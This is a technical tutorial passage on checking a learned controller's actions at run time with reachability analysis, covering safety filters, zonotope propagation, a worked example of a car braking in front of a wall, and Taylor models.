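# Checking each action of a learned controller at run time with reachable sets

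## What is checked in one control period

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine by a rule learned from data or trial and error, usually a neural network. Engineers train such controllers to fly drones, balance robots and drive cars. But nobody can tell by reading a network's weights that it will never steer the machine into a wall. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of methods. For model-free reinforcement learning, where the controller learns from rewards without a model of the machine, it lists "none intrinsic".

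One way to guard against unsafe actions is to put a second program between the network and the machine, leaving the network unchanged. Many times a second, the network proposes an action, and the second program uses a model of the machine's physics to compute every state the action could lead to. The program lets the action through if none of those states is a crash and a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over. Engineers call this method run-time assurance, a safety filter or a shield, and they call the computation of possible states reachability analysis.

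### The plant, the controller and the unsafe set

Control engineers call the machine the plant, and describe its motion by a differential equation:

x' = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading, x' is its rate of change, and u is the action. The disturbance w covers what the rest of the equation leaves out, such as wind, slopes and rough roads. The value of w at a given moment is unknown, but the method assumes that it stays inside a known bounded set W.

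In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, for example, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested a converted Cadillac SRX on real drives. Their model of the car has seven state variables: two position coordinates, speed, heading, the rate of turn, the angle at which the car slips sideways, and the angle of the front wheels. The disturbance may vary over time in any way within its bounds, so the analysis also covers a push that changes direction in step with the car's own swaying, which could do more harm than a steady one. With such bounds, the analysis can establish that no collision can happen under the stated assumptions. If the bounds hold only with some probability, say 99.999%, Althoff and Dolan claim safety only with a corresponding probability.

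The learned controller proposes one action at the start of each control period, and the plant holds that action until the next one arrives. On the model race car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022), a control period lasts a twentieth of a second. The checking program receives a steering angle and a speed, and treats the controller as a black box, so the check is the same whether a neural network, a formula or a person chose those values. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case in which a person was the controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and an automatic system monitoring for imminent collision with the ground rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of its dive.

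The unsafe set contains the states that the plant must never enter. Musau and colleagues build theirs from the obstacles on the track, the track walls, and every place the other cars could reach in the time under consideration. They also enlarge the controlled car's predicted positions to account for the size of its body.

### Reachable sets, enclosures and false alarms

The reachable set R(t) contains every state the plant can be in at time t, over all starting states consistent with the sensor readings and all possible courses of the disturbance. Each simulation yields only one member of this set, so even a thousand simulations may miss a crash. Althoff and Dolan calculate that simulating only the extreme cases would take 2^(n + m + o) runs, for n state variables, m inputs and o parameters, and would still miss disturbances that change over time.

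Computing R(t) exactly is possible for very few plants. According to Musau and colleagues, even for a linear differential equation it is possible only if the equation's matrices have a particular eigenvalue structure. So programs compute an enclosure E(t), a set of simpler shape, such as a box, that provably contains R(t). The shape strongly affects how tightly E(t) fits R(t) and how fast a computer can process it.

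Reachability programs compute enclosures that each cover a short interval of time, because enclosures at single instants could miss a collision that happens between those instants. At 10 m/s, a car travels a metre in a tenth of a second, enough to pass through a thin post between two instants. Hobbs and colleagues raise this objection to checks that follow a simulated trajectory point by point, which strictly speaking do not prove that the plant stays safe between the points. The enclosures for successive intervals together form a flowpipe, which contains every state the plant can reach from now until a chosen time ahead, called the horizon.

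The check is sound because the flowpipe contains the reachable set. If the flowpipe does not touch the unsafe set, neither does the reachable set, so no possible motion of the plant up to the horizon enters an unsafe state. This holds however much larger the flowpipe is than the reachable set, so a loose enclosure never causes the program to accept a dangerous action.

The check will reject some safe actions. If the flowpipe touches an obstacle, the plant may really be able to hit it, or the overlap may involve only states in the enclosure that the plant cannot reach. The program cannot tell which without computing a tighter enclosure. Rejecting a safe action because the enclosure was too large is called a false alarm. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety function φ(s, a) that is 1 if the program has verified action a in state s and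 0 if it has not. The actions with value 1 form a subset of the safe actions, and the program fails to verify the rest because it uses an approximation.

A program that rejected every action would be sound but useless, because the learned controller would never control anything. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such a program would meet their own definition of a correct checker. False alarms can also reduce safety indirectly. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of the F-16 system, one pilot expected that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off. To reduce false alarms, most of the technical work on reachability at run time tries to make enclosures smaller without taking longer to compute them.

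The soundness argument requires R(t) to lie inside E(t). The mathematics guarantees this only for the plant that the equation describes. If the real car brakes worse than the modelled one, or a gust exceeds W, R(t) may leave E(t), and the program could accept an unsafe action.

### One action instead of the whole network

An alternative would be to verify the network once, before deployment. The proof would have to cover every state the plant might start in and every later response of the network, including how each response changes the network's next input. Musau and colleagues note that most techniques for analysing neural networks cannot handle networks as large as those in current use, which may have millions or billions of parameters. Their own learned controller steers from camera images, so the analysis would also need the image the camera would take from each predicted position, and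 they see no clear way to generate those images.

The surroundings are also open-ended. Pek, Koschi and Althoff observe in *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles* that even after traffic situations are sorted into clusters, there are too many to verify in practice.

Checking a single action avoids nearly all of this. The network's output is only one, two or three numbers, the starting states fill a small region around the current measurement, and the only obstacles to consider are those actually present. Hobbs and colleagues stress that verifying such a check doesn't take more effort when the controller is more complex, and doesn't have to be repeated when the controller changes, so a team can retrain the network and keep the same checker.

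The program has to produce a new proof in every control period, with perhaps a few hundredths of a second to compute it. The proof does not show whether the network drives well. If every action the network proposes fails the check, the car stays safe but makes no progress. Hobbs and colleagues warn against treating the check as a substitute for some level of confidence in the controller.

The idea is older than deep learning. In the Simplex architecture, developed during the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the plant, a simple and reliable one serves as a backup, and switching logic selects between them. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes a software technology for introducing a new, untrusted controller while the plant keeps running, and demonstrates it on a vapour deposition process from semiconductor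 manufacturing. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues still describe the simple controller as formally verified.

Designers of Simplex systems usually worked out the switching rule in advance. The move to computing reachable sets while the plant is running came partly from research on road vehicles, whose surroundings change too much for a fixed rule. In *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Althoff and Dolan (2011) reported a computation that ran faster than real time, so it could check a manoeuvre before the car had finished it. The Cadillac drives followed in the 2014 paper. In December of that year, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to Simplex in *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, combining an analysis made in advance with a reachability computation at run time. On a simulated or idealised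 benchmark, an inverted pendulum with limited motor force, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach, which is more than three times the size. Both designs were safe, so the only gain was fewer needless interventions.

### The cycle, step by step

Mehmood and colleagues give an unusually explicit account of what happens in each control period. Their plant moves in discrete steps, but the same order of events applies to a continuous plant.

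1. The program estimates the current state as a set. Sensors have errors, so the estimate is something like "position 0, give or take 10 cm". The computation itself also takes time, during which the plant keeps moving, so the set should describe the plant at the moment when the new action would take effect. Althoff and Dolan handle this by letting each new plan branch off from the old one at the point that the car will have reached when the verification is complete.

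2. The learned controller hands over its proposed action.

3. The program propagates this set through the model. For the length of one control period it applies the proposed action. From then on it applies the fallback controller, which is the trusted one, and it continues until the plant has come to rest or reached some other condition that can last indefinitely. The result is a single flowpipe with two parts.

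4. The program tests the flowpipe. No part of it may touch the unsafe set. In addition, the last enclosure must lie entirely within the terminal safe set, the states in which the fallback can keep the plant safe for good. For a car that can mean standing still at the roadside, and for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, it can mean circling.

5. If both tests succeed, the program accepts the action, applies it, and stores the fallback that goes with it. If either fails, the program discards the action and applies the fallback that it stored one period earlier.

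Rejecting an action is safe because the stored fallback has already been verified for the plant's current situation. When the previous action was accepted, the check covered one period of that action followed by the fallback, and the plant is now at the end of that period. The same reasoning applies in every period, so a verified fallback is always available as long as there was one at the start.

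The check includes the fallback because, as Mehmood and colleagues explain, inertia may make it too late to correct anything by the time the next state is unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It is not in the unsafe set because it has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Robotics researchers call this an inevitable collision state. The unsafe set does not contain such states, and for most plants nobody can write down a formula for them. Propagating the fallback avoids the need for one. If at least one complete way of stopping works from every state in the enclosure, then none of those states can be an inevitable collision state.

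Systems differ in when they return control to the learned controller. The checker of Mehmood and colleagues does so as soon as one of the controller's proposed actions passes the check. Musau and colleagues return control only after the controller has produced safe proposals for 30 control periods in a row (1.5 seconds), because rapid switching can itself make a vehicle unstable.

An engineer can also do part of the work before deployment by computing a large set of states from which safe control is always possible. The program then only has to show that the system will be inside that set after one period of the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues do this in their benchmarks. The drone controller in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) uses a related check, in which the states an action could lead to must avoid all obstacles and lie inside a second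 set, which the program computes backwards in time. If an action fails either condition, a replacement controller supplies another. Hobbs and colleagues regard the choice as a trade-off. A larger set computed in advance allows a shorter prediction at run time, but the set may be too hard to compute for complicated plants with many state variables, and a change in the surroundings can make it obsolete.

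### A car in front of a wall

A small example, close to one that Hobbs and colleagues use, shows how much depends on each part of the check. It can be worked by hand.

A car drives straight towards a wall 12 m ahead. Its position is 0 ± 0.1 m and its speed is 10 ± 0.1 m/s. A control period lasts 0.1 s. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops, then keep it stopped with the brakes. The learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².

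In this problem, the car gets furthest if it starts as far forward as possible, at the highest possible speed, and the disturbance pushes it forward the whole time. Calculating this one case therefore gives the front edge of the flowpipe.

Take the case without any disturbance first. The car may start at 0.1 m with a speed of 10.1 m/s. After 0.1 s of acceleration it has reached

0.1 + 10.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.12 m

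and its speed is 10.3 m/s. A car that brakes at a rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, here 10.3²/10 = 10.61 m. It stops by 11.73 m at the latest. That is short of the wall, and the program accepts.

If a disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s² can act in either direction, about the effect of a one-degree slope, the car may accelerate at 2.2 m/s² instead of 2 and brake at only 4.8 m/s² instead of 5. After the first 0.1 s, the position is still 1.12 m, to the nearest centimetre, and the speed is 10.32 m/s. But the braking distance grows to 10.32²/9.6 = 11.09 m and the bound becomes 12.22 m, so the program rejects the action.

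Suppose the controller had proposed to coast instead. In the worst case, the car is then at 1.11 m with a speed of 10.12 m/s after the first period and stops by 11.78 m, so the program accepts the action.

| Proposed action | Disturbance | Furthest position after 0.1 s | Highest speed after 0.1 s | Stops by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | none | 1.12 m | 10.30 m/s | 11.73 m | accept |
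| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | ±0.2 m/s² | 1.12 m | 10.32 m/s | 12.22 m | reject |
| Coast | ±0.2 m/s² | 1.11 m | 10.12 m/s | 11.78 m | accept |

Nearly all of the difference between the first two rows comes from the braking. The disturbance hardly moves the car during the tenth of a second under the learned controller, but the fallback needs more than two seconds to stop the car, and over that time the weak disturbance adds almost half a metre. As is typical of the method, the action being checked lasts one period, and most of the flowpipe covers the fallback.

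A test of only the first 0.1 s would accept all three rows, because the car never gets past 1.12 m and the wall is at 12 m. If the car continued at 10 m/s, the test would not reject an action until the wall was about a metre away, but the car needs ten metres to stop.

The bound of 12.22 m in the second row is exact, so the rejection was not a false alarm. A car that starts at the unfavourable end of every range, with a steady push from behind, would hit the wall. Most cars in that situation would not, and with zero disturbance the car would stop with at least 27 cm to spare. The program still rejects the action because its guarantee covers every disturbance in the set, not only the likely ones. The verdict also depends on the fallback. With brakes that can decelerate the car at 6 m/s², the same acceleration under the same disturbance would leave the car stopped at 10.30 m at the latest,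 and the program would accept the action.

A cruder enclosure can cause a false alarm. Coasting passes with 22 cm to spare, but if the program used an enclosure that added 30 cm of surplus to the front edge, the bound would be 12.08 m and the program would reject a safe action.

The car coasts, and a tenth of a second later the sensors measure its position as 1.0 m and its speed as 10 m/s, with the same tolerances as before. The controller proposes to coast again. The car is now a metre further forward, so the bound rises by a metre to 12.78 m, and the program rejects the proposal. It instead applies the braking it stored one period ago, which the earlier check showed would stop the car by 11.78 m at the latest. An overcautious checker would have made the car brake one period earlier.

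Hand calculation works here only because the worst case for the position is also the worst case for the speed. On a car that steers, the same slip can move one corner of the enclosure towards an obstacle and another away from it, so there is no single worst starting state to follow.

### Holding the proposed action for the whole horizon

A simpler check leaves out the fallback. The program computes the flowpipe as if the plant kept applying the proposed action until the horizon, and accepts the action if the flowpipe avoids the unsafe set. Musau and colleagues use this test on a one-tenth-scale race car, with a horizon of 1 s and a limit of 25 ms on computation time. They considered how long the car takes to stop from its top speed of 1.5 m/s when choosing the horizon.

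Holding the action constant throughout is appealing because the program then needs no model of the fallback controller. But the learned controller will propose a new action after one period, so the program checks a future that the system isn't meant to follow. It can therefore reject a safe action or accept an unsafe one.

In the example of the car and the wall, the test with a horizon of 1 s accepts accelerating at 2 m/s², because the car reaches at most 11.3 m under the disturbance. The full check rejected that action because the car may no longer be able to stop after one period of it. With a horizon of 2 s, the test rejects coasting because the car could reach 20.7 m, far beyond the wall, even though coasting for one period and then braking is safe.

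A longer horizon improves safety, at least in simple cases. A car that coasts at constant speed for the time it would need to stop covers twice its braking distance, so on a straight road a hold test with that horizon leaves more than enough room to brake. No such simple relation holds on a curved track among moving cars.

The experiments of Musau and colleagues mostly fit this account. In simulation, a controller that follows a fixed path had crashed in most of the settings with obstacles, but it had no collisions with the check switched on. The camera-based network also did better in most settings, but in one setting with obstacles, at 1.5 m/s, it still collided in four out of five runs. With a much longer horizon, there were no collisions, and the fallback was in charge much more of the time.

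The hold test accounts for only some of the remaining collisions. The fallback on this car was an unverified gap-following controller. In one slow setting, a controller that had never collided on its own collided in every run once the check could switch to that fallback. The authors claim a guarantee only for the reachability algorithm, not for the whole system, and they acknowledge that the car can enter a state from which every path ends in a collision.

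## Propagating boxes, polytopes and zonotopes

For a plant that steers, the program has to propagate a whole set of states through the differential equation, rather than the single worst case that was enough for the braking car. It can store that set as a box, a polytope or a zonotope.

### Three shapes

A box gives every state variable a lowest and a highest value. For example, a position between −0.1 and 0.1 m and a speed between 9.9 and 10.1 m/s define a two-dimensional box. A box needs only two numbers per variable, but it cannot express a relation between variables. If a car starts in this box and coasts for a second, a higher starting speed carries it further. A box around all the possible outcomes would include the lowest speed combined with the furthest position, which the car cannot reach from any starting point in the original box.

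A polytope is a bounded set with flat faces that is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A program can store it as a list of corners or as a list of inequalities, Hx ≤ d, in which each row describes one face. For the coasting car, the missing relation is one more face, which requires position minus one second times speed to be at most 0.1 m.

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, the generators:

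Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1 }

The numbers αᵢ are called the factors. One can draw a zonotope in the plane by sliding a point back and forth from the centre along the first generator, which gives a line segment. Sliding the segment along the second generator gives a parallelogram, and sliding the parallelogram along a third gives a hexagon. The result is always symmetric about its centre, so no zonotope is a triangle. A box is a zonotope whose generators each point along one axis. Programs usually store the generators as the columns of a matrix G.

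### What the operations cost

A check needs four operations on sets:

- A linear map multiplies every state in a set by the same matrix, which moves the set forward in time.
- The Minkowski sum of two sets, written A ⊕ B, adds every member of one to every member of the other. It brings in the disturbance.
- The convex hull of two sets is the smallest convex set that contains both, and it covers the motion between two points in time.
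- An intersection test decides whether a set touches an obstacle.

*Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) compares how the computation needed for such operations grows with the number n of state variables. The table gives the results for a square matrix and for sets with about as many generators as variables.

| Shape | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Convex hull | Intersection |
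|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | result is not a box | n | result is not a box | n |
| Polytope, by inequalities | n³ | 2ⁿ | faster than any power of n | constant |
| Polytope, by corners | n² · 2ⁿ | n · 2²ⁿ | constant | faster than any power of n |
| Zonotope | n³ | n | result is not a zonotope | result is not a zonotope |

The operations with constant entries take little computation because the program only joins two lists and leaves redundant corners or inequalities in place. The last column is for computing the intersection as a new set. A check only has to test whether the intersection is empty, which is easier.

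All four operations turn polytopes into polytopes, so a program can represent each result exactly and never has to replace it with a larger shape. But the descriptions of polytopes grow quickly with the dimension. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners. For a car model with seven state variables, like the one Althoff and Dolan used on their Cadillac, a box has 14 faces and 128 corners. With 20 variables, it has 40 faces and more than a million corners. To add two seven-dimensional boxes from their corners, the program forms 128 × 128 = 16,384 sums, most of which are not corners of the result. Storing inequalities avoids listing the corners, but a Minkowski sum can have many faces that neither original set had.

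The two operations in each step are exact and simple for zonotopes. A linear map M turns the centre c and generator matrix G into Mc and MG. A Minkowski sum adds the centres and concatenates the lists of generators. If a zonotope in seven dimensions starts with seven generators and gains seven more for the disturbance in each step, it has 42 generators after five steps. Storing them with the centre takes 7 × 43 = 301 numbers. The same set can have about 10.5 million facets, and a polytope in inequality form would need a row for each.

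The convex hull or intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope, so the program has to enclose it in a larger one. This matters little for a linear plant, because the algorithm below takes a convex hull only in the first step and can test for a collision without constructing an intersection.

### The algorithm for a linear plant

In 2005 Antoine Girard published a method for propagating zonotopes through a linear differential equation. JuliaReach's *A Reachability Algorithm*, a page from the documentation of a software library, shows it as a few dozen lines of code. The plant has the form

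x' = Ax + Bu + w

where the matrix A describes how the current state drives its own change, Bu is the effect of the action, and w is the disturbance from the bounded set W. The program divides time into steps of length δ, which can be a whole control period or a fraction of one.

1. The program computes the matrix exponential e^(Aδ) = I + Aδ + (Aδ)²/2 + (Aδ)³/6 + …. Without action or disturbance, a plant that starts at x is at e^(Aδ)x one step later. The matrix is the same for every starting state, so a single linear map moves the whole set.

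2. It encloses all states between time 0 and time δ. The convex hull of the starting set and the set at time δ contains every straight line from a start to its end. The plant's actual paths are curved, so the program enlarges the hull by an error box.

3. It computes a set V that contains every displacement the disturbance can cause within one step. This is roughly δW, plus another small error box, because a push early in the step has time to spread to other state variables.

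4. It obtains each further enclosure from the previous one, as e^(Aδ)Eₖ ⊕ V, shifted by the known effect of the action. It repeats this until it reaches the horizon.

Since the hull in the second step is not a zonotope, Girard's method covers it with one. If c and gᵢ are the centre and generators of the starting set, and c* and gᵢ* are those of the set one time step later, the covering zonotope has the centre ½(c + c*). Its generators are ½(gᵢ + gᵢ*) and ½(gᵢ − gᵢ*) for every i, and ½(c − c*), which stretches the set along the line from c to c*.

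Everything the check proves depends on the error box being the right size. One line of the JuliaReach code wrongly divides the error term by the size of the starting set. The bound requires multiplication because, in a linear plant, doubling the starting state doubles the whole path, including its deviation from a straight line.

The known action and the unknown disturbance also need different treatment within a step. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) splits a set of inputs into its centre and a remainder that contains zero. Any effect the remainder can have on the plant in half a step is also possible in a full step, because the remainder can stay at zero for the first half. The remainder's reachable set at the end of the step therefore covers every earlier moment in the step. A constant input cannot stay at zero and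 then change, so the program has to enclose its changing effect separately.

A shorter step gives a smaller error box, but the program needs more steps to reach the horizon. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, describe a program that tries a long step and, if the resulting enclosure fails the safety test, goes back and tries a shorter one. Each longer step is the shortest step doubled one or more times. Because the matrix for 2δ is the square of the matrix for δ, the program evaluates the computationally demanding series only once. On a suite of benchmarks with many state variables, it consistently outperformed the other tools they tried.

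Each Minkowski sum appends the generators of V, so the number of generators rises with every step. Time and memory then grow with the square of the number of steps, unless the program regularly replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators (order reduction). High dimension is a smaller obstacle. In 2007, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs*, computed zonotopes for linear plants with up to 100 state variables within a few seconds.

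### The first step of the braking car

The car in front of the wall is a linear plant with two state variables, position and speed. It starts at 0 ± 0.1 m with a speed of 10 ± 0.1 m/s, so the starting zonotope has centre (0, 10) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The learned controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s.

For this plant the series for the matrix exponential ends after two terms, so the linear map adds 0.1 times the speed to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. It moves the centre to (1, 10) and the generators to (0.1, 0) and (0.01, 0.1). The second generator is now tilted, because a car that starts 0.1 m/s faster is 1 cm further ahead after a tenth of a second. The acceleration adds ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01 m and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s, which puts the centre at (1.01, 10.2).

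The disturbance of up to 0.2 m/s² can shift the position by at most 0.001 m and the speed by at most 0.02 m/s. A box with these half-widths contributes the generators (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.02). The complete result is

centre (1.01, 10.2), generators (0.1, 0), (0.01, 0.1), (0.001, 0), (0, 0.02)

The furthest position is the centre's first entry plus the absolute values of the generators' first entries: 1.01 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0 = 1.121 m. The same sum over the second entries gives a top speed of 10.2 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 10.32 m/s. Both match the earlier hand calculation.

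The zonotope is still slightly too large, because the disturbance box includes a push that moves the car forward by the full millimetre and also slows it by 0.02 m/s, and no real push can do both.

For the time between the two instants, the program needs the hull and the error box. Halfway through the period, the accelerating car is 2.5 mm behind a car that covers the same distance at constant speed, so the error box must cover at least this gap. Without the disturbance and the error box, Girard's covering zonotope extends from −0.11 m to 1.12 m. Its front edge is exact, but its rear edge is 1 cm behind the rearmost position the car can have, because a zonotope must be symmetric.

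In the next period, the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The same steps give the centre (2.005, 9.7), six generators and a furthest position of 2.129 m. Calculating the single worst case by hand also gives 2.129 m.

A box would have given the same front edges, since more speed never moves this car backwards. Zonotopes have an advantage when the plant's motion rotates the set. A square turned by 45 degrees is still a zonotope with two generators, but the smallest upright box around it has twice its area. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports this drawback for an earlier method that uses boxes to track errors in a vehicle's attitude.

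### Testing for a collision

The wall occupies every position from 12 m onwards. Such a region, with one flat boundary, is called a half-space, and an inequality a·x ≥ b describes it. Here a is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The largest value of a·x in a zonotope is

ρ(a) = a·c + |a·g₁| + … + |a·gₚ|

because each factor can independently take the value 1 or −1, whichever pushes further towards the wall. The zonotope misses the half-space exactly when ρ(a) is less than b. For the wall, a is (1, 0), each product a·gᵢ is just the generator's first entry, and the test compares 1.121 with 12.

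This test is never conservative in itself, so a false alarm can only come from the zonotope.

The program can also use the formula to check that the enclosure of the final states lies in the terminal safe set, if that set is a polytope. Each face has an inequality h·x ≤ d, and the program verifies that ρ(h) ≤ d, which requires one direction per face. Bjørn and colleagues use this to save work during propagation. The value of ρ for a Minkowski sum of two sets is the sum of their separate values, so their program can add numbers for these few directions instead of accumulating generators.

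An obstacle such as a parked car is a polytope rather than a half-space. A point is outside a polytope if it violates at least one of the inequalities. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, build their collision constraints on this fact. For a plain zonotope, the test looks for one face h·x ≤ d such that

h·c − |h·g₁| − … − |h·gₚ| > d

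The left side is the smallest value of h·x in the zonotope. If it exceeds d, the whole zonotope lies beyond that face and cannot touch the obstacle. One such face is enough, but it must be the same face for the entire zonotope.

This condition proves safety when it holds, but it can fail even when there is a clear gap. For example, suppose a square post extends 0.5 m from the origin in each direction, and the zonotope of positions has centre (0.8, 0.8) and generators (0.6, −0.6) and (0.1, 0.1). The zonotope is a diagonal strip that passes the post's upper right corner. Its smallest x-coordinate is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1 m, which is less than 0.5 m, and the same holds for y. The strip therefore doesn't lie entirely beyond any one face, and the test raises a false alarm. Yet x + y is at least 1.4 m everywhere in the strip and at most 1 m in the post, so the two are 28 cm apart.

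The simple test fails here because the line that separates the two shapes runs diagonally, while the post's faces are horizontal and vertical. In the plane, adding the directions perpendicular to the generators makes the test exact, because two polygons that do not touch always have a separating line parallel to an edge of one of them. In more dimensions, the program can use a linear-programming solver to check whether any factors between −1 and 1 satisfy all the obstacle's inequalities at once. This test is also exact, but slower than computing a few sums. The plane is usually enough for ground vehicles. Obstacles restrict only the position, so the program can drop the generator entries for other quantities, such as speed and heading, and test what remains.

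In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026) run such tests before they send any command to two laboratory robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a small car. A language model proposes the actions. For each robot, a program then propagates zonotopes over a short horizon and checks that the robot avoids obstacles, stays inside a safe corridor and keeps clear of the other robot. If any check fails, the robots hold or stop. Checking that the robots keep clear of each other means comparing two zonotopes. Two zonotopes with centres c₁ and c₂ overlap exactly when the zonotope with centre c₁ − c₂ and the generators of both contains the zero vector.

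### Linearising a nonlinear plant

Most vehicles are nonlinear plants. For example, a car with speed v and heading θ moves forward at v cos θ, which is not a linear function of v and θ. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss apply the linear algorithm to such plants in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* by treating the linearization error as an additional disturbance.

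In each time step, the program replaces f by its tangent at a point z* near the centre of the current set, where z combines the state and the action. According to Taylor's theorem, the resulting error in the i-th component of f is

Lᵢ = ½ (z − z*)ᵀ Jᵢ(ξ) (z − z*)

Here Jᵢ contains the second derivatives of that component, and ξ is some unknown point between z* and z. Since ξ is unknown, the program uses the largest absolute value that each second derivative takes anywhere in the set. For z − z* it uses the half-widths γ of the set, which for a zonotope centred on z* are the sums of the absolute generator entries:

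|Lᵢ| ≤ ½ γᵀ max|Jᵢ| γ

The half-widths appear twice, so doubling the width of the set makes the error bound at least four times as large. For example, suppose a car drives at exactly 10 m/s with an uncertain heading θ near zero. Its forward speed is 10 cos θ, whose tangent at θ = 0 is the constant 10 and whose second derivative is at most 10 in size. If the heading is uncertain by 0.1 radians, about six degrees, the error bound is ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05 m/s, and at 0.2 radians it is 0.2 m/s. The bound allows for error in both directions, although turning away from straight ahead can only reduce the car's forward speed.

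The error bound and the enclosure for a step each depend on the other, so Althoff, Stursberg and Buss start with a guessed error bound. The program enlarges the linear result by everything an error of that size could cause, then evaluates the error formula over the enlarged set. If the formula gives no more than the guessed bound, the enclosure is valid.

If it gives more, the program splits the zonotope. It halves one generator g and makes two copies, with centres c + ½g and c − ½g. Each copy is smaller, so its tangent fits better, but the program now has two sets to propagate. In their example of an oscillator with only two state variables, repeated splitting produced several sets in a single time step, and the computation took 76 seconds. For a chain of water tanks over 100 time steps, the computation took 18 seconds with 6 tanks and 704 seconds with 30. These times are for MATLAB on a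 desktop computer from around 2008, but a check at run time must finish within a few hundredths of a second.

Over a longer horizon, a larger set leads to a larger error bound, which enlarges the set again, and Huang and colleagues point out that each enlargement causes an even larger one in the next step. They reduce this problem by changing the coordinates. For some vehicles, including multirotors, the deviation from a planned path obeys an almost linear equation in suitable coordinates, so the program has to bound only the small terms that involve the disturbance. In their tests, the resulting enclosures remained valid under disturbances for which a standard method using ordinary attitude angles lost its guarantee. In real quadrotor flights, they contained every measured attitude error.

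For its drone check, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* linearises the drone's motion and computes each successor set with a simpler formula, A𝓘 ⊕ B𝓤 ⊕ W, where 𝓘 is the current set, 𝓤 is the set of actions under consideration, and A and B now describe a whole time step. The formula doesn't cover the time between steps, so it encloses the real drone's positions only at the sampled instants. It also has no term for the linearisation error, so W must be large enough to cover that error as well as the wind.

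Conservative linearisation works best when the plant's motion keeps the set small, for instance because a feedback controller pulls neighbouring paths together. When the set spreads, the 2021 review by Althoff and colleagues recommends keeping more terms of the Taylor series. This reduces the remaining error but makes the set curved. For example, cars that leave the same point at the same speed with slightly different headings end up along an arc, and any convex shape around that arc also contains the empty space inside the curve.

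## Enclosing nonlinear motion with Taylor models

A car drives for one second at 10 m/s, and its heading is somewhere between −0.2 and 0.2 radians. It ends on an arc 10 m from its starting point. Linearisation covers this arc with a strip 40 cm deep, because the error bound of 0.2 m/s applies in both directions. A polynomial can follow the arc itself. If the heading is 0.2a, with a between −1 and 1, the forward distance is within a millimetre of 10 − 0.2a² metres.

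A Taylor model stores such a polynomial together with its margin of error. It consists of a polynomial p and an interval I, the remainder, and it encloses a function f over a domain D if

f(x) − p(x) lies in I, for every x in D

The order of the model is the highest power that p may contain. Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed the method. In *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan extended it to plants that switch between different equations, and they point out that a zonotope is a Taylor model of order 1.

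### Adding and multiplying Taylor models

For the heading θ = 0.2a, two models of order 2 are

cos θ: 1 − 0.02a² + [0, 0.0001]

sin θ: 0.2a + [−0.0014, 0.0014]

To add them, the program adds the polynomials and the intervals separately, which gives 1 + 0.2a − 0.02a² + [−0.0014, 0.0015].

Multiplication takes more care. The product of the polynomials is 0.2a − 0.004a³, and the second term exceeds order 2. Since a³ stays between −1 and 1, that term is never larger than 0.004, so the program deletes it from the polynomial and widens the remainder by 0.004 on each side. The old remainders contribute too. The sine's remainder gets multiplied by at most 1, which adds 0.0014, and the cosine's by at most 0.2, which adds 0.00002. The product of the two remainders is negligible. Rounded outwards, the result is

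cos θ sin θ: 0.2a + [−0.0055, 0.0055]

The exact product at a = 1 is 0.1947, which is 0.0053 below the polynomial and just inside the interval. Programs also move terms of permitted order into the remainder when their coefficients are tiny. *Rigorous Function Calculi in Ariadne* (2023), which describes the mathematics behind a reachability tool, attributes the efficiency of Taylor models to this practice.

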